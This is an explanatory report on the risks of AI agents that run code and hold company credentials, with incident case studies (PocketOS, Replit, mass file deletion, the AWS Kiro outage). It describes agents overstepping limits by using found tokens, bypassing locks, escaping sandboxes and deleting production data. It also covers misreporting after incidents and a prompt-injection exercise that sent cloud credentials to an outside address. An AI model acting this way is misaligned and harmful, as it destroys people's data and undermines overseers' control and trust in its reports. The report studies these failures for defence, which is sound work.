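# Risks of giving AI agents the power to execute code and access company systems: mistakes, harmful instructions and deliberate manipulation

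## What an agent with access can do, and three ways it causes damage

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by taking actions through software tools, often many in a row. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Over 2025 and 2026, companies have let agents run commands on employees' computers, change files, query databases and send email, and have given them the passwords and keys the work requires. Programming is still the main use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million actions by agents that run on the company's Claude models, and nearly half of those actions were software engineering. Most of the actions were minor. Claude classified them, though it could see little of the surrounding systems, and rated 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

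An agent that can execute code and access company systems can cause damage in three ways. It can make a mistake, follow a harmful instruction from its user, or be manipulated by someone. In each case, the agent's access limits how much harm it can do, so this section first explains how a program that produces text gets that access.

### From a request to a command

Suppose a programmer types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tests are small programs that check whether a larger program works correctly, and some of them report errors. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that without tools, the model can only answer in text. An ordinary program around the model, called a harness, turns some of that text into actions.

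*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text specifying a tool and its input, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

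Anthropic's guide lists a likely sequence for the failing tests: the agent runs the tests and reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. In a sample run of a similar request that Anthropic gives developers, the test command returns three failures, and the model then opens the relevant file and its tests. The programmer specified only the result, and the model chose the commands.

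Now suppose that one test fails because the program cannot connect to its database. The agent looks for the connection settings, finds a file with a database password in it, and runs a command that uses it. This takes no special feature, because Claude Code can run any command that the programmer could run from the same terminal. If the programmer's account has access to the production system, the live system that the company and its customers depend on, the agent's commands can reach it too.

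### Authority comes with the credential

The programmer wanted a test repaired, but what the agent can do to the database depends on the password. A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may act there, and many credentials work for anyone who has them, without further proof. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for one common type, defines a "bearer token" as one that any party in possession of it can use in the same ways as any other. A database that receives a delete command with a valid token can check what the token permits, but it can't check whether the command matches the programmer's request, because it never receives that request.

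Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. A company can do this by issuing narrow tokens, such as one that works for a single database and expires after an hour. Often nobody does this for an agent, because credentials are already available in the environment where it starts. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, uses the term "ambient authority" for the keys, network access and system rights that an agent inherits from its environment. Goel gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools and ran it ten times in each of several scenarios. In one scenario, the agent used a general command line in 40% of runs for work that needed only reading and writing files. In another, with secrets stored in the environment, it did something unsafe in every run. Because the scenarios were built to expose problems and each was run only ten times,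 the results don't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use.

The agent's authority can also exceed that of the person who gives it orders. Goel describes a company assistant that works under the company's credentials. An employee who isn't allowed to open a code repository can ask the assistant, which is allowed, to fetch its contents. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that does for a less privileged party what that party could not do alone. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, treats an agent's privileges as the direct measure of the risk it can introduce.

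### Error, harmful instruction, manipulation

An unintended error is harm that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a computation on a shared cluster. The agent listed the jobs, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic separates honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges what it is touching, from overeager actions, where the agent understands the goal but exceeds its authorization to reach it. It also allows for the possibility of a model pursuing its own goal, which the company said it was not seeing in practice at the time.

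A harmful instruction is a request from the agent's own user that causes damage if the agent carries it out, whether the user is malicious or careless. The six agencies imagine an agent that installs security patches and has broad rights to change files. An insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs, which an investigator would later want to read. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

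Manipulation means deceiving or hijacking an agent. A user can do it with a false pretext, and a third party can do it without access to the agent. The usual third-party method is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, web page or file. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an AI model to score job applications. One candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it for interview.

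Developers have sorted the risks in much the same way. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025) covered Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at screenshots and clicking. It sorted risks by which party might be "misaligned": the user might ask for a harmful task, the model might make a harmful mistake, or the website might be hostile. OpenAI's main defenses against these were, in order, training the model to refuse harmful tasks, having it ask for confirmation before consequential steps, and adding a monitor for prompt injections. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divided the risks into user misuse, model misbehavior and external attackers.

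Anthropic's headings nearly match OpenAI's, but each covers more. OpenAI's rules for Operator's users deal with things like fraud, illegal goods and harassment, and don't obviously cover a user who is merely careless. Anthropic's "user misuse" includes someone who tells the agent to run a destructive command without understanding it. The mistakes OpenAI found in testing were slips, such as an email to the wrong recipient. Under "model misbehavior", Anthropic lists things that take skill, including cases where models escaped a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what code can access) to finish a task. It says that more capable models make fewer obvious errors and are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. For outside attacks, OpenAI described a hostile website, while Anthropic lists tools, files, network connections and conventional attacks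 on the software that runs the agent. Some of these differences arise simply because one agent works in a browser and the other on a programmer's machine. Still, the broader scope of "model misbehavior" seems to be a real change, since an agent that causes harm by skillfully getting around restrictions needs different handling from one that makes clumsy mistakes.

### Where the routes blur

OpenAI's document lists prompt injection as "the final category for model mistakes", a few pages after giving it a separate category. The categories overlap because every successful injection is also a mistake by the model, which has followed a planted instruction it should have ignored. It is more useful to ask who set up the error, though sometimes this is unclear.

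*Overeager Coding Agents*, a paper from May 2026, describes a test in which a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and one is a backup that holds the only copy of the production credentials. Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five. The paper counts an action as overeager if it falls outside what the prompt authorized, "explicitly or implicitly", and either changes something or reads something sensitive. Whether the deletions meet that definition depends mostly on what the request implicitly authorized. One could also say that the user gave a harmful instruction without thinking.

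The wording of the request does matter. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports on a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which agents received harmless tasks. Claude Code took overeager actions in 0.0% of cases when the prompt explicitly stated what the agent was authorized to do, and in 17.1% when it did not. One more sentence from the user would have removed the measured problem, but a competent colleague would not need that sentence. The survey suggests that the agent was matching its actions to a declared scope when it should have inferred the limits from the task. Nobody asked to lose the credentials, so "unintended error" is a better label than "the user's fault", even where the user could have prevented the loss.

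An agent can also cause damage when it tries to be helpful and does more than it was asked or allowed to do. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) collects what three developers reported about their own models in 2026. Moonshot AI described "excessive proactiveness" in Kimi K3. Anthropic reported rare attempts by Claude Mythos 5 to get around restrictions to achieve a user's goal. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, when the user had only asked it to keep the job alive.

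Lim and Neo also ran their own test, in which they cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another AI model simulate the user and the computer from there on. In one scenario, the system rejected the agent's credential while a colleague's valid one sat in a nearby file. The three models tested, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, used the colleague's credential in between 1 and 6 of the 100 sessions. In another scenario, the agent had to edit a file that the system had locked against changes. When the project's instruction file expressly prohibited bypassing such locks, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing them entirely, but Kimi K3 continued. An explicit rule therefore helps a lot with some models, but a company cannot assume it will help as much with the model it uses.

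The hardest case to classify is one in which an attacker tricks the user into giving the agent a harmful instruction. In February 2026, in an authorized exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt read like routine setup work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it in Claude Code, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. The employee meant no harm and didn't know what the prompt contained. Anthropic classes this as prompt injection through the user, and adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Any defense that relies on checking what the user wants will struggle here, because the user did submit the instruction.

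### Why a model can take data for instructions

Developers have largely solved a version of this problem in older software. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a field on a web page, and the database executes it. The remedy is to send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately. The database handles commands and data differently, so it never interprets the input as a command.

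A language model has no such division. It processes text as tokens, short chunks represented as numbers, and predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. The harness adds the contents of every file and web page the agent opens to the prompt that holds the user's request, so the model receives instructions in a file and instructions from the user as text in one input. Codex labels the parts of its prompt with roles such as "system", "developer" and "user" to indicate how much weight each should have, and developers train models to put real instructions above text that only looks like an instruction. This makes the confusion rarer. But the labels are also part of the input, and the model follows them only because of its training, with no mechanism comparable to the database engine's separation to enforce them.

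David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A company should therefore assume that an injection could, at worst, let an attacker do anything they could do by using the agent's tools directly, and should decide on that basis which tools to give the agent.

### Supervision and containment

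Anthropic distinguishes two broad ways to keep an agent from doing harm, supervision and containment. Under supervision, a human or a second AI model judges each action. The familiar form is the permission prompt, which asks a human to approve an action before the agent takes it. Containment limits what the agent can do through controls outside the model, which hold whatever the agent tries. These include a sandbox, a narrow credential, or an egress control, which is a rule on where the agent's environment may send data.

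OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings in Codex. The sandbox limits what the agent can access, typically to the current project folder with the network switched off, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. A user can let the agent work freely inside the sandbox and ask only when it needs to go outside it, or can choose what OpenAI calls full access, which removes the file and network limits and the approval prompts.

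Supervision can take purpose into account. Deleting a folder may be right in one task and disastrous in another, and telling which requires judging the task. But the person or model that judges may be tired, hurried or fooled. Containment does not depend on such judgments. In Anthropic's example, a credential that never enters the sandbox cannot be stolen from there, whether the attempt originates with a user, an inventive model or an attacker. Containment therefore also covers cases that are hard to classify, such as that of a deceived employee.

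A boundary that keeps an agent out of the production database also stops it from repairing that database. Goel points out that it is hard to reduce agents' authority without disrupting the work they are there to do. A boundary may also not cover every tool the agent uses. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to Codex's own command tool, while tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Inside the boundary, the agent can still ruin anything it can write to.

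### Probability times damage

Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The second part, called the blast radius, is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. A rough estimate of expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by the average damage it causes.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent makes one harmful error per 10,000 actions and takes 2,000 actions a week. The chance of at least one harmful error in a week is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. Over a year of 104,000 actions, that chance rises above 99.99%, and the company should expect about ten such errors. An agent ten times as reliable would still have about a 65% chance of making at least one in the year.

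The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they probably are not. An agent that misreads a task at the start may get the next twenty actions wrong for the same reason, so errors would be concentrated in fewer but worse weeks. Manipulation has no fixed rate, because an attacker chooses when to act and can try again.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the average harmful error costs $20,000 when the agent holds credentials for the production system and $200 when it works on a copy that someone can restore in an afternoon. If the same agent makes ten such errors a year in either case, they cost $200,000 on the production system and $2,000 on the copy. To save as much by using a better model instead, the company would need one that makes one-hundredth as many errors.

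The damage figure depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic warns that no such copy exists for changes to databases, deployed software and other remote systems. In Anthropic's usage study, 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, 16 of the imaginary agent's 2,000 actions each week would be irreversible.

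An average also hides the worst case, which matters most to a small company. Such a company might survive ten losses of $20,000 but not the loss of all its customer records. The blast radius describes that worst case, and it has been growing. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that training and safeguards had steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage rose with the agents' abilities and access. By then Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier.

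## PocketOS, April 2026: a production database deleted with a credential the agent found

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was on the servers of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. Nobody had asked for the deletion and no account mentions an attacker, so this was an error. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and Railway both published accounts within days.

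### One request, nine seconds

Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy where developers try changes before customers see them. It ran into a "credential mismatch" and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a block of disk storage attached to a service.

The agent needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which PocketOS's services appear. The agent used it to send a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs give Railway commands. The token was valid, so Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the production data. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they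 disappeared too. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, too fast for a person watching the screen to step in.

The models that Lim and Neo tested also sometimes used a credential they came across, and Anthropic has logged agents inside its own company searching for credentials. If Lim and Neo's lowest rate, 1 session in 100, held in ordinary work, a developer whose agent met this situation fifty times would have about a 40% chance of seeing it use the credential at least once. The developer might also see dozens of harmless sessions first and conclude that the agent could be trusted.

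### How long the outage lasted and what came back

The published dates differ slightly. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* puts the deletion on 24 April, matching Crane's description of a Friday afternoon. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, dates Crane's post to 25 April. Futurism reports that Crane made the claim on the Friday, which is probably a mistake because the post describes Saturday morning.

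That Saturday, people arrived to pick up rental cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up since then were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

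News reports such as *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (Farrant, 2026) describe an outage of more than 30 hours. In Crane's post, that figure is the time that had passed since the deletion, and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps. Recovering the missing three months of data took longer. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces a post from Monday 27 April, about three days after the deletion, in which Crane says Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had just told him that the data was recovered.

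Accounts of the recovery seem to conflict. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". PC Gamer's *Here we go again* says Railway recovered a more recent backup. Yet Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported on 4 May that PocketOS had recovered from the three-month-old backup and still had significant gaps. The same article quotes a Railway employee, Sarah Bedell, saying that Railway had restored the data. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss".

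Most of this fits together if Crane restored the old backup on the Saturday and Railway restored newer data by the Monday. The reports of lasting loss would then describe the period in between. Only Railway says that every record came back, as Crane wrote only that Railway had recovered the data. The permanent loss was probably small, and the main damage was a weekend of emergency work for PocketOS and its customers.

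Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes, and that Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Bedell told Chandler that much of the delay happened because a support engineer thought somebody else was already handling the case.

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and Live Science was still waiting for Anthropic to reply. The information about Cursor's safeguards in this case therefore comes from Crane, an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers.

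### The causes, one at a time

**The agent's choice.** If the agent had stopped at the mismatch and asked, PocketOS would have lost nothing. Instead, it overeagerly used a credential that nobody had given it for this task, and it apparently took a production volume for a staging one, which was an honest mistake. Avoiding either misjudgment would have saved the production data, but PocketOS could not guarantee the agent's judgment. Crane expected vendors to tell him he should have used a better model, so he stresses that he was paying for Anthropic's flagship.

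The agent later quoted a standing instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked. Crane says the rules it cited were consistent with Cursor's own instructions and with PocketOS's rules for the project. Git tracks versions of source code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. An agent could therefore have deleted the database without breaking the letter of the rule, but following the rule's obvious purpose would have prevented the loss.

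A rule that named databases and storage might have worked better, as an explicit prohibition did with two of Lim and Neo's three models. But such a rule is only text in the model's prompt, which Railway's servers never received. Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the token system and in the code that handles deletions.

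Cursor also advertises guardrails that are stronger than instructions. Crane quotes its documentation, which says they can stop commands that might alter or destroy production systems, but his post doesn't establish why they failed to stop this one. He also cites a December 2025 case involving Plan Mode, a Cursor setting meant to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. A user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A Cursor team member attributed this to a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits. Companies should therefore test whether an agent can get past a vendor's enforced limits before relying on them.

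Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unrestricted access, but Railway's *Public API* documentation describes project tokens that work in only one environment of one project. The token in Crane's file was the broadest kind, which can access everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

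Whether a narrower token would have prevented the loss depends on what it was limited to. A staging-only token should have failed against a production volume. But Crane wanted to manage domains for live services, which presumably required a production token, and that might still have allowed the deletion. A token that could only edit domains would certainly have prevented it. Railway mentions no such limit in its descriptions of account, workspace and project tokens, so Crane's complaint seems fair on this point.

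Keeping the token off the computer would also have stopped the agent from deleting the database this way. Many commenters blamed Crane for having it there, and Baba Aissa's headline quotes one who found it "entirely this guy's fault". Crane accepted part of the criticism in a reply that PC Gamer reprints, saying "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer". But he also compared the missing safeguards to airbags that a driver had paid for and the carmaker never installed.

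**No confirmation on deletion.** Railway's website gave people 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Crane wants a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. That would have prevented the loss if the person asked to confirm had read the request. His first example, typing the volume's name, wouldn't stop an agent, because an agent can type the name too. Approval by text message would work if the agent had no access to the phone.

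With a 48-hour delay before the deletion became permanent, the database would still have gone offline. But Crane noticed within minutes and could probably have undone the deletion the same afternoon, which would have meant a short outage instead of a three-day crisis.

Railway had warning of this gap. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for any copy of a database from before the evening of 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the API call deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window covers only the website. This behavior was documented, and the employee treated it that way.

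**Backups on the same volume.** Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists the caveat that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Backups stored elsewhere would have greatly reduced the loss, though they would not have prevented the deletion or the outage. With a daily backup in a separate place, PocketOS would have been missing at most about a day of bookings when it restored on Saturday, instead of three months.

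Abdelwahab disputes that the backups were gone. He says the deletion request only made them look unavailable on the website, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery. Crane could not reach the backups himself that weekend, so how quickly he recovered depended on Railway's support queue. PocketOS would not have had to wait for Railway if it had kept a recent copy of its own.

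Delayed deletion and separate backups help whatever the reason for a deletion, and Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, seems to have reasoned the same way. As Chandler recounts, Claude Code deleted that site's production database in March 2026 while trying to clear away duplicates it had created by mistake, and Amazon's cloud service restored the data within a day. Grigorev then made more backups in more places, tested every day that they could be restored, and switched on deletion protection, none of which changed the agent itself.

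### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The reply began with a profane order never to guess, apparently one of the agent's own instructions. The agent then wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, had not read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record", and the press widely called it a confession.

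The model produced this reply by prediction, like all its text, and by then the conversation contained the rules, the deletion and a question from the person whose database was gone. A fluent apology follows naturally from that material, whether or not it describes what produced the earlier deletion request. The model keeps no separate log of its reasons to consult. Live Science adds that agents are known to try to please the user, and an upset user would expect an apology.

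The reply itself gives grounds for doubt. In it, the agent admits breaking a rule about git commands, although the deletion involved no git command. That looks more like an answer fitted to an accusation than a memory of having considered the rule. The reply also can't support PC Gamer's inference that the AI knew it was going against its guidelines and went ahead anyway. The rules were still in the prompt when the agent wrote the reply, so its ability to quote them afterwards doesn't show that they influenced its decision.

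Parts of the agent's reply can be checked. A log of its tool calls would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation or looked up which environment the volume belonged to, and the user's messages would show that nobody had requested a deletion. Railway has confirmed the token and the request. But only the agent's word supports its statement about what it guessed. Anything it wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, though still imperfect, since models don't always write out the reasons for their choices. Crane published the apology and the final command, but not the steps in between. Futurism points out that his account relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis.

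The right fix depends on why the agent deleted the database. If it mistook production for staging, clearer labels or a compulsory lookup before each deletion might have prevented the loss. If it understood the risk and went ahead, labels would not have helped, and the fault lies in the model's training. The published evidence slightly favors the first explanation, but only because the agent itself gave that explanation.

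### Replit, July 2025

An earlier case gives a clearer reason to distrust what an agent says afterwards. Replit's agent builds applications from plain-language requests, and the company's servers also run them. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, was trying out the product and had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes without permission. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and a similar number of companies.

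This agent apologized too, for "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not bring the data back. Lemkin tried it anyway and it worked. The agent's claim was easy to test, but a more trusting user might have given up on data that was still there. After an incident, a company should try every means of recovery itself, whatever the agent reports.

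In both cases, people had prohibited an action in words but left the agent technically able to take it. Lemkin's freeze existed only as messages in a chat, whereas in a conventional release system, a freeze often means that the system rejects everyone's changes. The Replit agent could already reach the live database, while the PocketOS agent had to find a token first. Replit was also in a better position to fix the problem, because it supplied both the agent and the hosting. In the PocketOS case, control of the agent and hosting was split among Cursor, Anthropic, Railway and PocketOS itself.

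Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes. Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, so that an agent developing an application would no longer work on its live data. That would have prevented Lemkin's loss, and better rollback would have reduced it. Replit also promised a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss a project with the agent without the agent being able to change it. An agent in this mode could not ignore a freeze, provided the mode has no bug like the one in Cursor's Plan Mode.

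### What Railway changed

Railway changed its API within about a week. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that volumes deleted through the API now stay recoverable for 48 hours, as they do when deleted on the website, and gives the PocketOS deletion as the reason. Abdelwahab says the company also delayed the deletion of backups and would reconsider how users choose a token's scope. In Latent Space's podcast *Railway* that May, Cooper said it was "not a matter of if, but when" an AI agent set loose on live infrastructure without safe ways to copy and test would destroy the production database.

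Railway's tokens changed less. In a later support thread, *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a customer worried about losing production data asks for a read-only token for an agent. The accepted answer is that Railway has none, and it suggests instructing the agent to ask permission before doing anything destructive, the kind of safeguard that had failed at PocketOS.

The same answer points to Railway's MCP server, which is built for agents and uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside services. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. The server also doesn't restrict a broad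 token left in a file, which an agent can still send straight to the API. If an agent deleted a volume that way again, the customer could restore it, provided someone noticed within the 48-hour window.

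## Mistakes within granted permissions: 48,000 deleted files and an Amazon cloud outage

The PocketOS agent had to find a token before it could delete anything, but the access an agent has for its task is often enough to do serious damage. In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files from a Windows computer in 103 seconds, using ordinary access to the developer's own folders.

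TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces these figures to a Reddit post that is no longer online. Press accounts rely on that post, so the details come from the developer. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

### A test copy with links into the original

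The software analyzes historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told Claude Code to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the original working files alone. The first ten of eleven repairs went well. The last involved rebuilding the "mirror", the test copy in which the agent tried out its fixes. Antipov writes that the agent found an existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first.

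The mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but opens a different one, so the other folder's files appear to be stored there. Microsoft's *Hard links and junctions* says the other folder can be on another volume of the same computer. The developer probably used junctions so that the mirror could work with the live data without copying it.

Suppose the mirror has a folder called "prices" that is a junction to the "prices" folder in the live project. Each price file then has two paths, one through the mirror and one through the live project, but there is only one copy of the file. Deleting the junction itself removes only the link, but deleting the files inside it deletes them from the live project.

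The agent's script did the second. According to its log, it deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer counts the other 48,218 as live files, so about 13% of the deletions were intended.

### Why the deletion looked correct

The developer wanted to replace the old mirror with a new one, and every file the script deleted had an address that appeared to be inside the old mirror. Windows allowed the deletions because the developer's account had permission to delete the live files too. A trial run that listed the files without deleting them might not have revealed the problem, since it would have shown 55,550 addresses in the mirror and looked fine unless the reader knew that the mirror should be much smaller. A script can avoid this mistake by checking where each folder leads before entering it, or by never entering junctions.

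By Anthropic's definition, this was an honest mistake rather than an overeager action. The agent's plan followed the instruction to leave the originals alone, but the agent had a false belief about the folders. Explicit rules can do only so much against this kind of mistake. An explicit ban worked on most of the models that Lim and Neo tested, but the file lock in those tests was in plain view. Here the agent would have had to recognize the junctions before it could apply the rule. A permission prompt has a similar weakness, because a developer asked to approve deleting the old mirror would probably have agreed.

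The agent reported the damage itself, as Fadilpašić noted in *'I broke something'* (2026). That was more useful than the Replit agent's false claim that rollback wouldn't work, but the report came after the script had finished. The script deleted about 540 files a second on average, so a developer who stopped it after ten seconds could still have lost more than 5,000 files.

### Why the version history did not help

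Git could have restored earlier versions of the files, but it normally keeps a project's local history in a hidden folder inside the project, and the script reached that folder too. InternetUA reports that Git's index, which lists the project's files, survived, but the stored contents did not. Git could still display thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

PocketOS had a similar problem, because its backups were on the volume that its agent deleted. No account mentions Claude Code's automatic file copies helping either, probably because a script, not Claude Code's own editing tool, deleted the files. Reddit users suggested trying file-recovery programs and Windows' shadow copies, which are snapshots of a disk, so some of the deleted files may not be permanently lost.

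An up-to-date backup on another machine would have allowed the developer to recover the files. The developer admitted having no current copy in a remote Git repository, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that Reddit users heavily criticized this. With a remote repository, the developer could have restored all tracked files as of the last upload. Large data files often need a separate backup. Any backup is also only safe from the agent if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete the backup.

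The developer could have prevented the loss by running the agent under a separate Windows account that could read the live files but not change or delete them. Windows applies a file's permissions whichever address a program uses to reach it, so the script would have deleted the mirror's 7,332 files and failed to delete the rest. The "read-only" box in a file's properties gives weaker protection, because a script can override it. Using a separate account is slightly less convenient, because someone with more rights has to move each finished repair into the live project.

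A sandbox might have worked too. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on Windows without WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. Even with WSL2, the sandbox could have protected the live project only if the project was outside the area where it allowed changes.

Other reports from 2026 describe similar confusions. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's agent reports losing about 240 GB of data, including the contents of a Downloads folder. The user had redirected that folder and several others to a second drive, which may have misled the agent. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* attributes the deletion to the model mistaking the user's home directory for a temporary backup. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing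 deletion safeguards*, also from Tom's Hardware, blames a clash between variables, the names under which a script stores things such as a folder's location. In at least the last two cases, as with the junctions, the command targeted something other than what the agent thought it did.

### Amazon and the Financial Times

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption the previous December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the software, settings and computing resources that a service runs on.

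In a published reply, Amazon confirmed an interruption but blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It also said no customer had contacted the company about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

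The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief without giving its length, and doesn't deny that Kiro was making the changes or that Kiro chose to delete the environment. But the 13-hour figure and the claim that Kiro made that choice depend on unnamed sources. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never released its internal report on the cause. The Financial Times also described a second incident, which AWS says happened elsewhere in Amazon, but too little is public to establish what went wrong there.

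### Can it be both an agent's error and an access error?

If the Financial Times's sources are right, the outage required both a decision to delete the environment and a role that permitted it. AWS would presumably have rejected the deletion if the agent had been given the role Amazon intended, and Cost Explorer would probably have stayed up if the agent had chosen a less drastic repair, even with the broad role. The event can therefore be both an agent's error and an access-control error, which makes "user error, not AI error" a false choice.

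Amazon is right that a misconfigured role can cause the same trouble with any developer tool, or when someone works by hand, but it doesn't follow that an engineer with the same role would have deleted a live environment to fix a problem. If many engineers had used the role for months without an outage, the agent's decision would look like the important difference, but if the role was new, there would be little to compare. Amazon hasn't published the role's history.

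It is also unclear whether a person approved the deletion. Amazon's spokesperson said that Kiro requests authorization before every action by default, though users can configure this. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* reports that Kiro's changes normally needed sign-off from two people, but that Kiro had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended. If an engineer read and approved the plan, the engineer shared the error of judgment. But a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention. If so, no person reviewed the decision.

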